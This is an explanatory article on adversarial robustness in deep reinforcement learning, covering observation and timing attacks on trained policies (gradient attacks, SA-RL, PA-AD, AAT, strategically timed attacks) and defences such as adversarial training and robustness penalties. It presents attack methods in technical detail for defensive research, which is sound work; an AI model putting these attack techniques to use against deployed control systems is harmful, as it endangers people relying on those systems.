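# Adversarial training and fine-tuning against input-dependent and time-dependent weaknesses in reinforcement learning policies

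## What these vulnerabilities are

Adversarial training and adversarial fine-tuning are methods for repairing policies produced by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to increase those rewards. The policy is now usually a neural network. A policy can earn high rewards on average and still fail on certain inputs, or when something disturbs it at certain moments of the task. Both methods train the policy on such inputs and disturbances, or on a mathematical stand-in for them, so that it learns to act well in those cases too.

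Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to attack trained policies through their inputs. On four Atari games, shifting each pixel by at most 0.001 of the brightness range, too little for an ordinary 8-bit image to record, often cut the score by half or more. Kos (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found crafted changes about ten times as effective as random noise, and Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that an attacker benefits from choosing when to attack. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) introduced opponents that defeat a policy using only legal moves. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, provided the formal model that many later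 defences use.

### The decision process

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $p(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. For a simulated walking robot, the state might list joint angles and speeds, the action might be a set of motor torques, and the reward might grow with the distance covered at each step.

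An episode is one run of the task from start to end, divided into numbered time steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, and the policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, turns it into a probability for each action. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, while a stochastic policy spreads it over several. In the simplest case the observation is the state itself, but often it contains only part of the state. For example, a single frame of the video game Pong shows the ball's position but not its speed. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, use this partially observable case as their general model, which also specifies the probability of each observation in each state.

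The return is the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A policy's nominal return is its average return when nobody attacks it, and its worst-case return is its average return under the most damaging attack the rules allow.

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definitions of three further quantities, which measure how good a state or an action is. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage of that action is the difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. If the agent takes a bad action once and then returns to following $\pi$, its expected return from that point falls by $V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s,a)$, which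 is the advantage with its sign reversed. A critical step is one at which this drop is much larger than elsewhere.

### Failures that depend on inputs and on time

An observation-dependent vulnerability is a failure that occurs when the policy receives particular inputs, whether somebody altered them or the environment produced them. A time-dependent vulnerability is a failure whose occurrence or severity depends on the step of the episode at which something disturbs the policy. One failure can be both. In Lin and colleagues' example from Pong, misreading the screen has no consequence while the ball is far from the paddle but loses the point when the ball is close.

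The weights of a finished policy normally stay fixed during an episode, but its behaviour can still depend directly on time if it has a clock or memory. A policy with neither gives the same action probabilities whenever it receives the same input, so its behaviour varies over an episode only because the states vary. A policy with a clock can behave differently in the same state at different times, so *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes such a policy as a separate rule for each time step, each with its own value function. A policy with memory, typically a recurrent network that carries an internal summary from one step to the next, can also behave differently in the same state because the summary changes as the episode goes on.

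*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a simple example. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every later step there gives a reward of -1. The best policy is to stay in A until the last step and then jump, but an agent that can't observe the time does best by never jumping.

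Now suppose an episode has ten steps, with no discounting, and an attacker can trick the agent into jumping early. A jump at the first step earns 1 and then loses 9, for a return of −8. A jump at the ninth step earns 1 and then loses 1, for a return of 0. The policy with the clock would otherwise have earned 1, so jumping at the first step lowers its return by 9 and jumping at the ninth lowers it by 1. The policy without the clock would otherwise have earned 0, so jumping at the first step lowers its return by 8 and jumping at the ninth doesn't change it. The mistake happens in the same state in every case, but for both policies the loss depends on the step.

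Damage can also outlast the attack. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an attacker that alters observations for the first $K$ steps and then stops. From step $K$ the agents follow their normal policy again, but they start from the state the attack left them in, which harms their performance for the rest of the episode. Damage can also persist through an agent's memory, because a false observation can corrupt its internal summary of past observations as well as its next action. On 20 simulated control tasks, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026, *ARB4WM*) tested four agents that plan with a learned recurrent model of the world. They found early or frequent disturbances especially harmful.

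### Attacks on the observation

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five points where an attacker can interfere with reinforcement learning: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Zhang and colleagues (2020) model attacks on the observations alone. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds an attacker $\nu$ to the ordinary process. The attacker replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, before the policy receives it. The policy then acts with probabilities $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, but the next state still depends on the true state $s$ and the action taken. For example, an error in a car's position reading does not move the car, but it can cause the policy to steer into a wall.

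An attacker free to substitute any state at all would make the problem trivial, so the model confines it to an allowed set $B(s)$. In most experiments this set contains every input in which no single number differs from its true value by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues (2020) set it to 1/255, one step of brightness, for Atari images. In their main tests of three simulated walking robots, they set it to 0.05 or 0.075 on rescaled sensor readings.

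For a fixed policy, the worst-case value of each state satisfies a recursive equation:

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

From left to right, the attacker picks the most damaging false state $\hat{s}$, the policy chooses an action based on it, and the transition rule $p$ applies that action to the true state. The attacker also has to look ahead, because $\tilde{V}(s')$ includes all the damage the attacker can do later. A false input that does little damage now may steer the agent to a state where the next one does a great deal.

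This makes the attacker's task a reinforcement learning problem too, with the fixed policy as part of the environment. The attacker's actions are the false states it may present, and its reward at each step is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, used this to train attackers with an ordinary learning algorithm that needed no access to the policy's internals. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, an undefended policy earned a reward of 5,687 when nobody attacked it. The strongest earlier attack cut that to 268, and the learned attacker cut it to −872. In such cases the robot moved away from its goal instead of just stopping.

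The argument holds only while the policy stays fixed. Retraining changes the attacker's environment, so an attacker that was close to optimal against the old policy may be a poor test of the new one.

### Why the best defence may need randomness or memory

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that this is not guaranteed under observation attacks, using an example with three states arranged in a loop. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns 1 for moving out of the first state and 1 for staying in either of the others. The discount factor is 0.99, so a policy that earns 1 at every step is worth 100. The attacker can make any state look like any other.

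| Policy | Worst case from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 (best without an attacker) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin in every state | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy that would earn 100 without an attacker earns nothing with one, because the attacker presents state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when it is anywhere else. The coin-toss policy still earns 50 because it ignores the observation. No deterministic memoryless policy does at least as well from all three states. However, always staying earns 100 from states 2 and 3, compared with 50 for the coin toss. Any policy that earns 100 from both must stay whatever it observes, so it earns nothing from state 1. No memoryless policy is therefore best from every starting state, and anyone training one has to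 decide which starting states matter most.

Memory helps for a different reason. When the attacker is fixed and the agent is learning, the agent faces a partially observable problem. It cannot see the true state, but it can use earlier observations and actions, along with the current observation, to infer it. Zhang and colleagues (2021) illustrate this on a small grid with a goal and several traps, where the attacker may report the agent's position as any neighbouring cell. The best ordinary policy, stored as an exact table rather than a neural network, repeatedly walked into a trap. A policy with eight internal memory states earned close to the full reward against the same attacker.

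Memory alone is not a defence, though. In the same paper's experiments on four simulated robots, recurrent policies without adversarial training did somewhat better under attack than memoryless ones on three robots and worse on the fourth. Under the strongest attack, every recurrent policy still lost more than half of its nominal return. On the two-legged Walker2d robot, the worst measured return was 1,086 without memory and 1,259 with it. When both kinds of policy had trained against a learned attacker, the recurrent one did better on all four robots, and the Walker2d returns rose to 2,213 without memory and 3,219 with it.

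It is debatable how much these impossibility results matter in practice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, point out that the problem arises only where two inputs within the budget require different actions. They prove that if small changes never alter which action is best, a deterministic policy without memory is optimal under attack, and the same policy is optimal without an attack. They argue that exceptions to this condition are very rare in complicated tasks. On this view, the weakness lies mostly in the trained network, which only approximates the ideal policy. They construct a case in which the network's estimates of $Q$ are close to correct on average and it picks a wrong action in very few states, yet in nearly every state the attacker can change the input to one that the network handles wrongly.

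This plausibly explains why changes too small to see can make a policy for an Atari game fail. It is less reassuring than it looks, because even if exceptional states are rare, a mistake in one can do serious harm, as it would at the edge of a drop.

### Limits on timing, and the narrow bridge

The budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far the attacker may change an observation. A second limit restricts how often. Lin and colleagues write it with a switch $b_t$ for each of the $L$ steps of an episode, equal to 1 if the attacker acts at step $t$ and 0 if it does not:

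$$\bar{s}_t = s_t + b_t\delta_t, \qquad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{L} b_t \le \Gamma$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the change to the observation, $\bar{s}_t$ is what the policy receives, and $\Gamma$ is the largest number of steps the attacker may disturb. The attacker chooses the switches and the changes to minimize the return. Before the limit applies, there are $2^L$ ways to set the switches, too many to try, so practical attackers use rules of thumb to find critical steps. On five Atari games, Lin and colleagues used a rough rule to lower the return as much as an attack on every step would, while attacking about a quarter as often.

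A worked example shows what a choice of moment is worth. A robot makes a trip of five steps. At four of them it is on open ground, and one wrong action costs 1 unit of return. At the remaining step it is on a narrow bridge, and one wrong action costs 100. The attacker may disturb a single step ($L = 5$, $\Gamma = 1$), and we assume that a disturbance always produces the wrong action. If the attacker picks the step at random, the average cost is

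$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 100}{5} = 20.8$$

An attacker that picks the bridge makes the robot lose 100 every time. Both cases have the same policy, disturbance size and number of disturbances.

Longer episodes widen the gap. With 999 steps on open ground and one on the bridge, a random disturbance lowers the reward by about 1.1 on average, which makes the policy look robust, but an attack timed to hit the bridge still lowers it by 100. Even in the five-step version, ten randomly timed trials all miss the bridge about 11% of the time. Average-case testing hides the weakness because it weights each step by how often it occurs.

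Random testing misses rare inputs in the same way. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had trained for 300,000 episodes and fell about once in 110,000. A random test of several thousand episodes would most likely have found no falls. Reasonable confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in N requires at least N episodes. A search focused on risky starting positions found falls with about 3,100 times fewer episodes, and in a driving simulator the reduction was 198-fold.

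A cap on the number of attacks also affects the ideal defence. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) analyses a related setting in which the adversary can change the transition rule only a limited number of times. The best policy there depends on the current state and the number of changes so far, so it may act differently on two visits to the same state. This result applies only loosely to observation attacks, because an agent usually cannot tell which observations were false and so cannot count them.

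### Altered observations and genuine ones

In the attacks described so far, the attacker tampers with the policy's observations. Many real adversaries cannot do this. A pedestrian, for example, can walk in front of a car's camera but cannot edit its feed. *Adversarial Policies* studied this case in simulated robot contests. In one contest, the victim wins by crossing a finish line, and researchers trained an opponent solely to stop it. That opponent never stood up, yet it won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. The victim's observations were all accurate, but the opponent's behaviour was far from anything the victim had seen in training.

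Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same effect even when perception was perfect. Their robot moves two boxes to a cart and receives the exact coordinates of everything in the scene, including a simulated human on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The human cannot affect the task. When trained to lower the robot's reward, the human learned to loiter near the edge of the map, and the robot froze. The robot's average return fell by up to 126%, and became negative because each step carries a small penalty. After Lim and Soh retrained the robots alongside a human who wandered more widely, the effect was no longer apparent. They warn that such broad coverage may be infeasible in more complex settings.

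A budget $\varepsilon$ makes sense as a limit on altered observations but means little for an opponent, who is limited by the rules of the game. The defender's learning problem also differs, as Zhang and colleagues (2021) note. It remains an ordinary Markov decision process against a fixed opponent whose moves act on the shared world, but becomes partially observable, and therefore harder, when a fixed attacker falsifies observations.

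A defender also has to choose where training starts. Adversarial training from scratch starts with an untrained network, which learns the task and the defence together. Zhang and colleagues (2021) start both the agent and the attacker as untrained networks and update them in turn. Adversarial fine-tuning starts with a policy that already performs the task and continues its training under attack. *Adversarial Policies* calls this the natural defence for a victim that keeps losing to one particular opponent. A practical advantage of fine-tuning is that the defender can examine the finished policy for actual failures before deciding what to train on.

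## Finding the inputs and moments at which a policy fails

The defender looks for failures in a trained policy by attacking it. At every step of an episode, the defender must choose whether to disturb the policy and, if so, which false observation within the budget to present. A better search makes for a better repair, because a policy retrained on weak attacks may not learn to resist strong ones.

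### Following the gradient

The gradient of a network's output with respect to its input gives the direction in which to move each input number to change that output fastest. The simplest attack takes a single step. It uses a loss $J$ that grows as the policy's preferred action becomes less likely, and shifts every number in the observation by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises $J$:

$$\hat{s} = s + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J(s))$$

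This "fast gradient sign method", which Kos used on Pong, requires one backward pass through the network. It pushes the policy away from its preferred action, regardless of how bad the replacement action is.

A critic can fill that gap. This is a second network, which many training algorithms produce along with the policy, that estimates the value of states or actions. If it estimates $Q(s,a)$, the attacker can start from the true state, $s^0 = s$, and take several small steps of size $\eta$ that lower the value of the action the policy chooses:

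$$s^{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{B(s)}\left[s^k - \eta\,\nabla_{s^k} Q\big(s^0, \pi(s^k)\big)\right]$$

The projection, $\mathrm{Proj}$, keeps each number within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. $Q$ always uses the true state $s^0$ because the action takes effect there, whatever the policy observed. An earlier version of the attack used $s^k$ in both $Q$ and the policy, which scores the action as if the false observation were true. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found the corrected form more successful.

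The attack relies on the critic's gradients, which can be misleading even if the critic was good enough for training. Some algorithms don't produce a suitable critic. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, learns only the state value $V(s)$. An attacker can instead look for an observation $\hat{s}$ that lowers $V(\hat{s})$, but an observation that looks like a bad situation may not cause a bad action. For example, a robot that wrongly senses it is about to fall might step more carefully. On the Walker2d robot, a PPO policy earned a reward of 4,620 without an attack and 4,589 under this one. Random noise did slightly more harm, reducing the reward to 4,480.

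Zhang and colleagues therefore built an attack called Robust SARSA, which trains a new critic for the finished policy. The defender runs the policy and records each state, action and reward along with the next state and action. The new critic then minimizes

$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s_i', a_i') - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \big[Q(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2$$

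The first sum makes the estimates agree with the recorded rewards. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes estimates that jump when the action changes only slightly, so that the gradient reflects real differences in value. The attack then takes the same gradient steps as before, but with the new critic. It cut the Walker2d return to 914.

The same paper offers an attack that takes less computation and needs no critic. It searches for the observation that changes the policy's action the most. The change is at its minimum, zero, at the true observation, so the gradient is also zero there and the search needs random noise to start. This attack barely affected Walker2d, leaving a return of 4,469, but on a simulated humanoid it cut the return from 5,271 to 1,140, nearly as far as Robust SARSA did. Testing it only on Walker2d would have made it look ineffective.

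### Attackers that learn to plan ahead

All of these attacks treat each step separately. The critic estimates future reward, but on the assumption that the policy will act normally from the next step on. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call such attacks myopic because they don't account for later attacks.

The learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues (2021), which later papers call SA-RL, looks ahead because it learns from the damage it does over whole episodes. At each step, its network outputs a change to every number in the observation, and the program clips these changes to fit the budget.

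This works for walking robots, whose observations contain between 11 and 111 numbers in these experiments, but it is much harder with images. The Atari policies that Lin and colleagues attacked receive four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so an attacker of this kind would have to choose 28,224 numbers at every step. When Sun and colleagues tried SA-RL on Pong with a budget of 0.0002, the policy still scored 20 out of 21. A simpler attack, which followed the gradient away from the preferred action, cut the score to −10.

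Their own method, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), makes the learning problem smaller. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so a learned network, the director, only has to pick the bad action it wants the policy to take. A separate search, the actor, then uses the policy's gradients to find an observation that induces the action $\hat{a}$:

$$g(\hat{a}, s) = \arg\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \Big[\pi(\hat{a}|\hat{s}) - \max_{a \neq \hat{a}} \pi(a|\hat{s})\Big]$$

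If the quantity in brackets is positive, $\hat{a}$ has become the policy's first choice. The director receives the negative of the agent's reward, so it learns which wrong actions do the most damage over the whole episode. For robots, the director outputs a target, such as a set of motor torques, and the actor brings the policy's output as close to that target as the budget allows. Against a policy that samples its actions, the director picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as it can. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one strongest attack always lies at this limit.

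With the same number of training steps as SA-RL, PA-AD cut the Pong score to −21, the lowest possible. On the Ant robot, which has 111 inputs, PA-AD cut the return to −2,580, compared with −872 for SA-RL.

Sun and colleagues prove that the best director produces the strongest possible attack, but in practice the actor solves its problem only approximately and training may not find the best director. On the HalfCheetah robot, SA-RL was the stronger attack: the policy's return was −660 under SA-RL and −356 under PA-AD.

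| Search method | Access to the policy | Computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | Gradients | One backward pass per attacked step | Ignores the cost of the wrong action |
| Gradient steps on the training critic | Gradients of policy and critic | Several backward passes per attacked step | Fails if the critic is poor |
| Robust SARSA | Gradients and recorded episodes | Training one new critic, then several passes per attacked step | Does not plan later attacks |
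| SA-RL | Ability to run it and alter its inputs | Training a network that outputs a whole observation | Learns poorly on images |
| PA-AD | As for SA-RL, plus gradients | Training a network that outputs an action, plus a gradient search at each step | Depends on the gradient search |

PA-AD needs access to the policy's gradients, which a defender normally has. In Sun and colleagues' robot experiments, PA-AD converged faster than SA-RL, took less running time and was less sensitive to its settings. These advantages matter when the defender has to train a new attacker after every change to the policy, as in alternating training.

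### Rules for choosing the moment

When the attacker may disturb only some steps, it also has to pick them. Lin and colleagues' strategically timed attack uses the gap between the probabilities of the most and least preferred actions:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s)$$

It attacks whenever the gap $c(s)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$, and tries to make the policy take its least preferred action. If the policy uses $Q$-values, a softmax function first converts them into probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where the temperature $T$ was 1 in the experiments. In Pong, the gap is small while the ball is far from the paddle and large when it is close. This rule was as effective as a constant attack on five Atari games, while disturbing only 25% of the steps on average.

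The gap measures how strongly the policy prefers one action, which is only a rough guide to how much a mistake would reduce the return. Suppose two states each have two actions, and the wrong action reduces the return by 5 in one state and 100 in the other. At a temperature of 1, the gaps are 0.987 and 1.000, so almost any threshold treats the states alike. A temperature of 50 would separate them, with gaps of 0.05 and 0.76, but the defender would need to know roughly how large the reductions are before choosing it. The rule can also skip a critical step because the policy has no strong preference there, even though a mistake may be especially easy to cause at such a step.

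Kos instead uses the critic's value estimate and attacks only when it exceeds a threshold (1.4 for Pong). The aim is to attack when the agent is close to earning a reward. This method attacked about 120 frames per episode and was much more effective than attacking every tenth frame, which attacked about 125. However, when the value is high, the agent may be doing so well that one mistake hardly matters. The rule also misses moments when the agent is losing but could still recover.

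Kos also found that calculating a new change every tenth frame and reusing it for the next nine frames worked as well as calculating one for every frame, and took less computation.

Other methods predict the states an attack will lead to. Lin and colleagues trained a network to predict future video frames, planned actions that would bring the agent to a chosen state, and altered the observations so that the policy took those actions. In three of the five games tested, they could steer the agent to a target up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. A defender could use the same method to check whether an attacker can drive the policy into a particular dangerous state.

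*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a critical-point attack, which predicts the states that would follow from candidate attacks, estimates the damage from each, and attacks at the step where the damage would be greatest. According to the survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the attack needed to alter one step in the driving simulator TORCS and two in Pong and Breakout. This is far fewer than the 25% of steps that Lin and colleagues attacked, but the method relies on knowledge of the task.

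The same paper's "antagonist" attack removes that requirement by learning when to attack. For each state, a trained network outputs a wrong action and a number between 0 and 1, and the attack goes ahead when the number exceeds 0.5. The attack needed fewer than five steps on four simulated robot tasks.

### When learned attackers strike first

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, trained attackers to choose when to interfere with an agent, then examined which moments they chose. In the task, CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and gets 1 point per step, up to 500. At each step the attacker could do nothing or force the agent to take the action with the lowest estimated value. The attacker lost 1 point for each forced action and, at the end of the episode, gained the points the agent had missed.

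Against policies from three different training algorithms, the attackers needed about seven to nine forced actions to remove roughly 490 of the 500 points, and they concentrated these actions in the first steps of the episode. Lin and colleagues' rule attacks wherever the preference gap is large, early or late, so Behzadan and Hsu somewhat misdescribe it when they present their result as contradicting an assumption that attacks work best near the end. They did not test the gap rule itself, so their result counts against any rule that favours late steps, but not necessarily against this one.

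This pattern arises because a CartPole episode ends when the pole tips too far, so every step the attacker waits gives the agent another point. The largest loss was 492 points, so the agent lasted only eight steps. The best moment to attack would be different in a task with one large reward near the end, or with a narrow bridge to cross halfway through.

The number of attacks allowed also affected which policy looked weakest. With a limit of ten forced actions, the attackers could ruin all three policies. With a limit of five, the losses were about 463, 268 and 224, so one policy was much more fragile than the others.

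These attackers could force any action, so the experiment isolates the effect of timing but doesn't show whether a small input change could have produced those actions. It still suggests a risk in training against attacks timed by a fixed rule. If the rule picks the wrong steps, the policy gets no practice at the steps that matter, and a test with the same rule won't reveal the gap. A safer approach is to let an attacker learn when to attack, penalize it for each attack, and compare it with the rule when both attack the same number of steps.

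### Fixed schedules and memory

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested fixed attack schedules on agents that plan with a learned recurrent model of the world. Their benchmark attacks every frame, one half of the episode, or every second, fourth or sixth frame. The table gives results for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of their four agents, on four simulated control tasks. A perfect score is 1, and each figure is an average over attack budgets from 0 to 0.12. The middle column gives the mean score under five gradient attacks with different aims.

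| Frames attacked | Score under gradient attacks | Score under random noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| First half | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Every 2nd | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Second half | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Every 4th | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Every 6th | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Three of these schedules attack half of the frames, and the early one does the most damage. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute this to the agent's memory, which carries early errors forward. An early attack also leaves the agent more of the episode to lose reward in, as in CartPole, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two effects.

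Attacks on every fourth or sixth frame did little more harm than noise, perhaps because the clean frames in between corrected the agent's memory. Infrequent attacks can still be harmful if they are well timed, and a fixed schedule hits critical steps only by chance. Lin and colleagues did as much damage by attacking a well-chosen quarter of the steps as by attacking every step, though against different agents and games.

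Lowering the critic's estimate of the current state barely affected Walker2d, but in the benchmark it was the strongest of the five attacks in 32 of 80 combinations of agent and task. Making the policy's actions more random was strongest in 28. Attacking the critic may work better in the benchmark because these agents' critic and policy use the same internal summary of the image, so a change that distorts the output of one tends to distort the output of the other.

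### An attacker that uses history

The attackers described so far choose each change based only on the current state. AAT, the attacker in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also uses the recent past. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It receives the preceding states, actions and input changes, and processes them over three time windows, the shortest five steps long. It limits the overall size of each change rather than the change to each pixel.

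AAT learns from recorded attacks. For each one it estimates an advantage, meaning how much better that input change served the attacker than was typical in the same situation. It then shrinks extreme estimates, which are often errors:

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda|A|}$$

Small advantages stay almost the same, and none can exceed $1/\lambda$ in size. During an attack, one network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a change to match that prediction. In Pong, this takes about 1.6 milliseconds per observation, compared with 5.3 milliseconds for the gradient attack in the same test.

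He and colleagues tried AAT on Pong policies that already had a defence: adversarial training, a robustness penalty, or training as a game against an attacker. These are the scores of policies trained with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns $Q$-values:

| Attack | Adversarial training | Robustness penalty | Game-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 18.9 | 18.0 |
| Gradient sign method | 16.1 | 17.4 | 16.6 |
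| Lin and colleagues' timing rule | 15.1 | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| PA-AD | −4.7 | −1.4 | −6.2 |
| AAT | −10.2 | −8.2 | −9.7 |

All three defences work against the two older attacks, but under PA-AD and AAT every one of these policies goes from winning clearly to losing. AAT was the strongest attack in 8 of the 12 combinations of three defences and four training algorithms. PA-AD was the strongest in two of the others, including the penalized policy trained with A3C, which scored −3.4 under PA-AD and −1.5 under AAT.

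He and colleagues attribute AAT's advantage to its use of history, but this is hard to establish from the comparison because AAT also differs from PA-AD in its network and training data. In theory, an attacker doesn't need history against a fixed policy without memory, because the attacker's task is then an ordinary Markov decision process. History may still make a good attack easier to learn, and it can matter in principle when the policy has memory that the attacker can corrupt.

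AAT also needs examples of successful attacks. It cut a DQN policy's score on the game Seaquest from 2,385 to 360 after learning from 20,000 recorded episodes in which the gradient attack had removed more than 80% of the reward. Episodes with losses of 50% to 80% worked almost as well, reducing the score to 367, but episodes from random attacks only reduced it to 2,326. AAT may therefore fail against a well-defended policy, because if existing attacks fail, there are few successful examples to learn from.

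### Choosing a search and recognizing a weak one

A defender should use the policy's gradients even if no real attacker could obtain them, because the aim is to find failures before an attacker does. When gradients are available, PA-AD is the best fit for images and large sets of sensor readings. SA-RL is still useful for small observations and for policies the defender can run but not inspect. Gradient attacks take little enough compute to run in every case, but they are much more useful for quickly exposing a weak policy than for confirming that a policy is robust.

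The defender also has to decide how many steps the attacker may disturb. Allowing attacks at every step gives the most severe test if the attacker is well trained. Allowing only a few shows which moments are critical and where extra training might help.

Several signs suggest that a search was too weak. The clearest is an attack that does no more harm than random noise. On the simulated humanoid, the policy earned 5,495 under Zhang and colleagues' (2020) critic attack, slightly more than the 5,271 it earned without an attack. Another sign is a learned attacker that does less damage than a simple gradient attack, as SA-RL did on Pong. The learned attacker could have made the same input changes, so its training must have fallen short. An attack that does less damage with a larger budget than with a smaller one also suggests a weak search, because the larger budget permits every change that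 the smaller one does.

A search can pass all these checks and still miss the worst attacks. Sun and colleagues tested an Ant policy trained with a robustness penalty, whose return was 4,292 without an attack. SA-RL, the strongest attack known until then, reduced the return to 2,511. PA-AD, with the same budget, reduced it to −1,296.

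## Penalising the policy for reacting to small input changes

An attack on observations works only if a small change in the input changes what the policy does. A defender can therefore add a robustness penalty to the training loss, which grows when the policy reacts to such changes:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the loss of an ordinary training algorithm such as PPO, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary training. If $\lambda$ is very large, the network can minimize the loss by responding to every observation the same way. Attacks then have no effect, but the policy is usually useless for its task.

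The agent gathers its episodes without an attacker. For each state it visits, the training program calculates how the network could have responded to other inputs within the budget, and uses the result to compute the penalty. This takes extra computation but no extra episodes, whereas alternating training also runs episodes to train an attacker.

### Bounding the network's output

Computing a penalty requires an estimate of how far the network's output can move as the observation ranges over the allowed set $B(s)$. A gradient search finds one bad input but may miss worse ones, so it can underestimate the change. Output bounds give a range that is certain to contain every possible output but may be too wide.

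Interval bound propagation pushes a range through the network one layer at a time. At the start, each input number lies within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. A layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector $b$. If the inputs have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, the results have

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with every entry made positive. The layer then applies a simple function to each number, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because this function never decreases, the program can apply it to the two ends of each range. It repeats these steps up to the last layer.

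The interval method gives ranges that are too wide because it treats units as independent. Suppose an input $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two units both output $x$, and a third subtracts one from the other. The third unit always outputs 0, but the interval method gives it a range from −0.2 to 0.2. The excess width tends to grow from layer to layer.

Convex relaxation reduces the slack by keeping each bound as a linear function of the original input. In the example, $x - x$ cancels and the range shrinks to 0. Some slack remains when a ReLU's input $z$ may be negative or positive, because the ReLU's graph has a bend and the method encloses it between straight lines. If $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the upper line is $u(z-l)/(u-l)$. For a range from −1 to 1, that line gives 0.5 at $z = 0$, where the ReLU gives 0.

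Both methods need only a constant factor more computation than running the network normally, and the interval method needs less than the other. Each gives the ranges as a formula in the network's weights, so training can adjust the weights to make the ranges narrower.

### SA-Reg: keeping the action probabilities steady

Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced the state-adversarial regularizer, or SA-Reg, which measures how far an attacker can shift the policy's action probabilities:

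$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SA}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)\right]$$

The theory uses total variation as the distance $D$. For a finite set of actions, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If a false observation changes the probabilities of two actions from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the total variation is 0.3. Total variation ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

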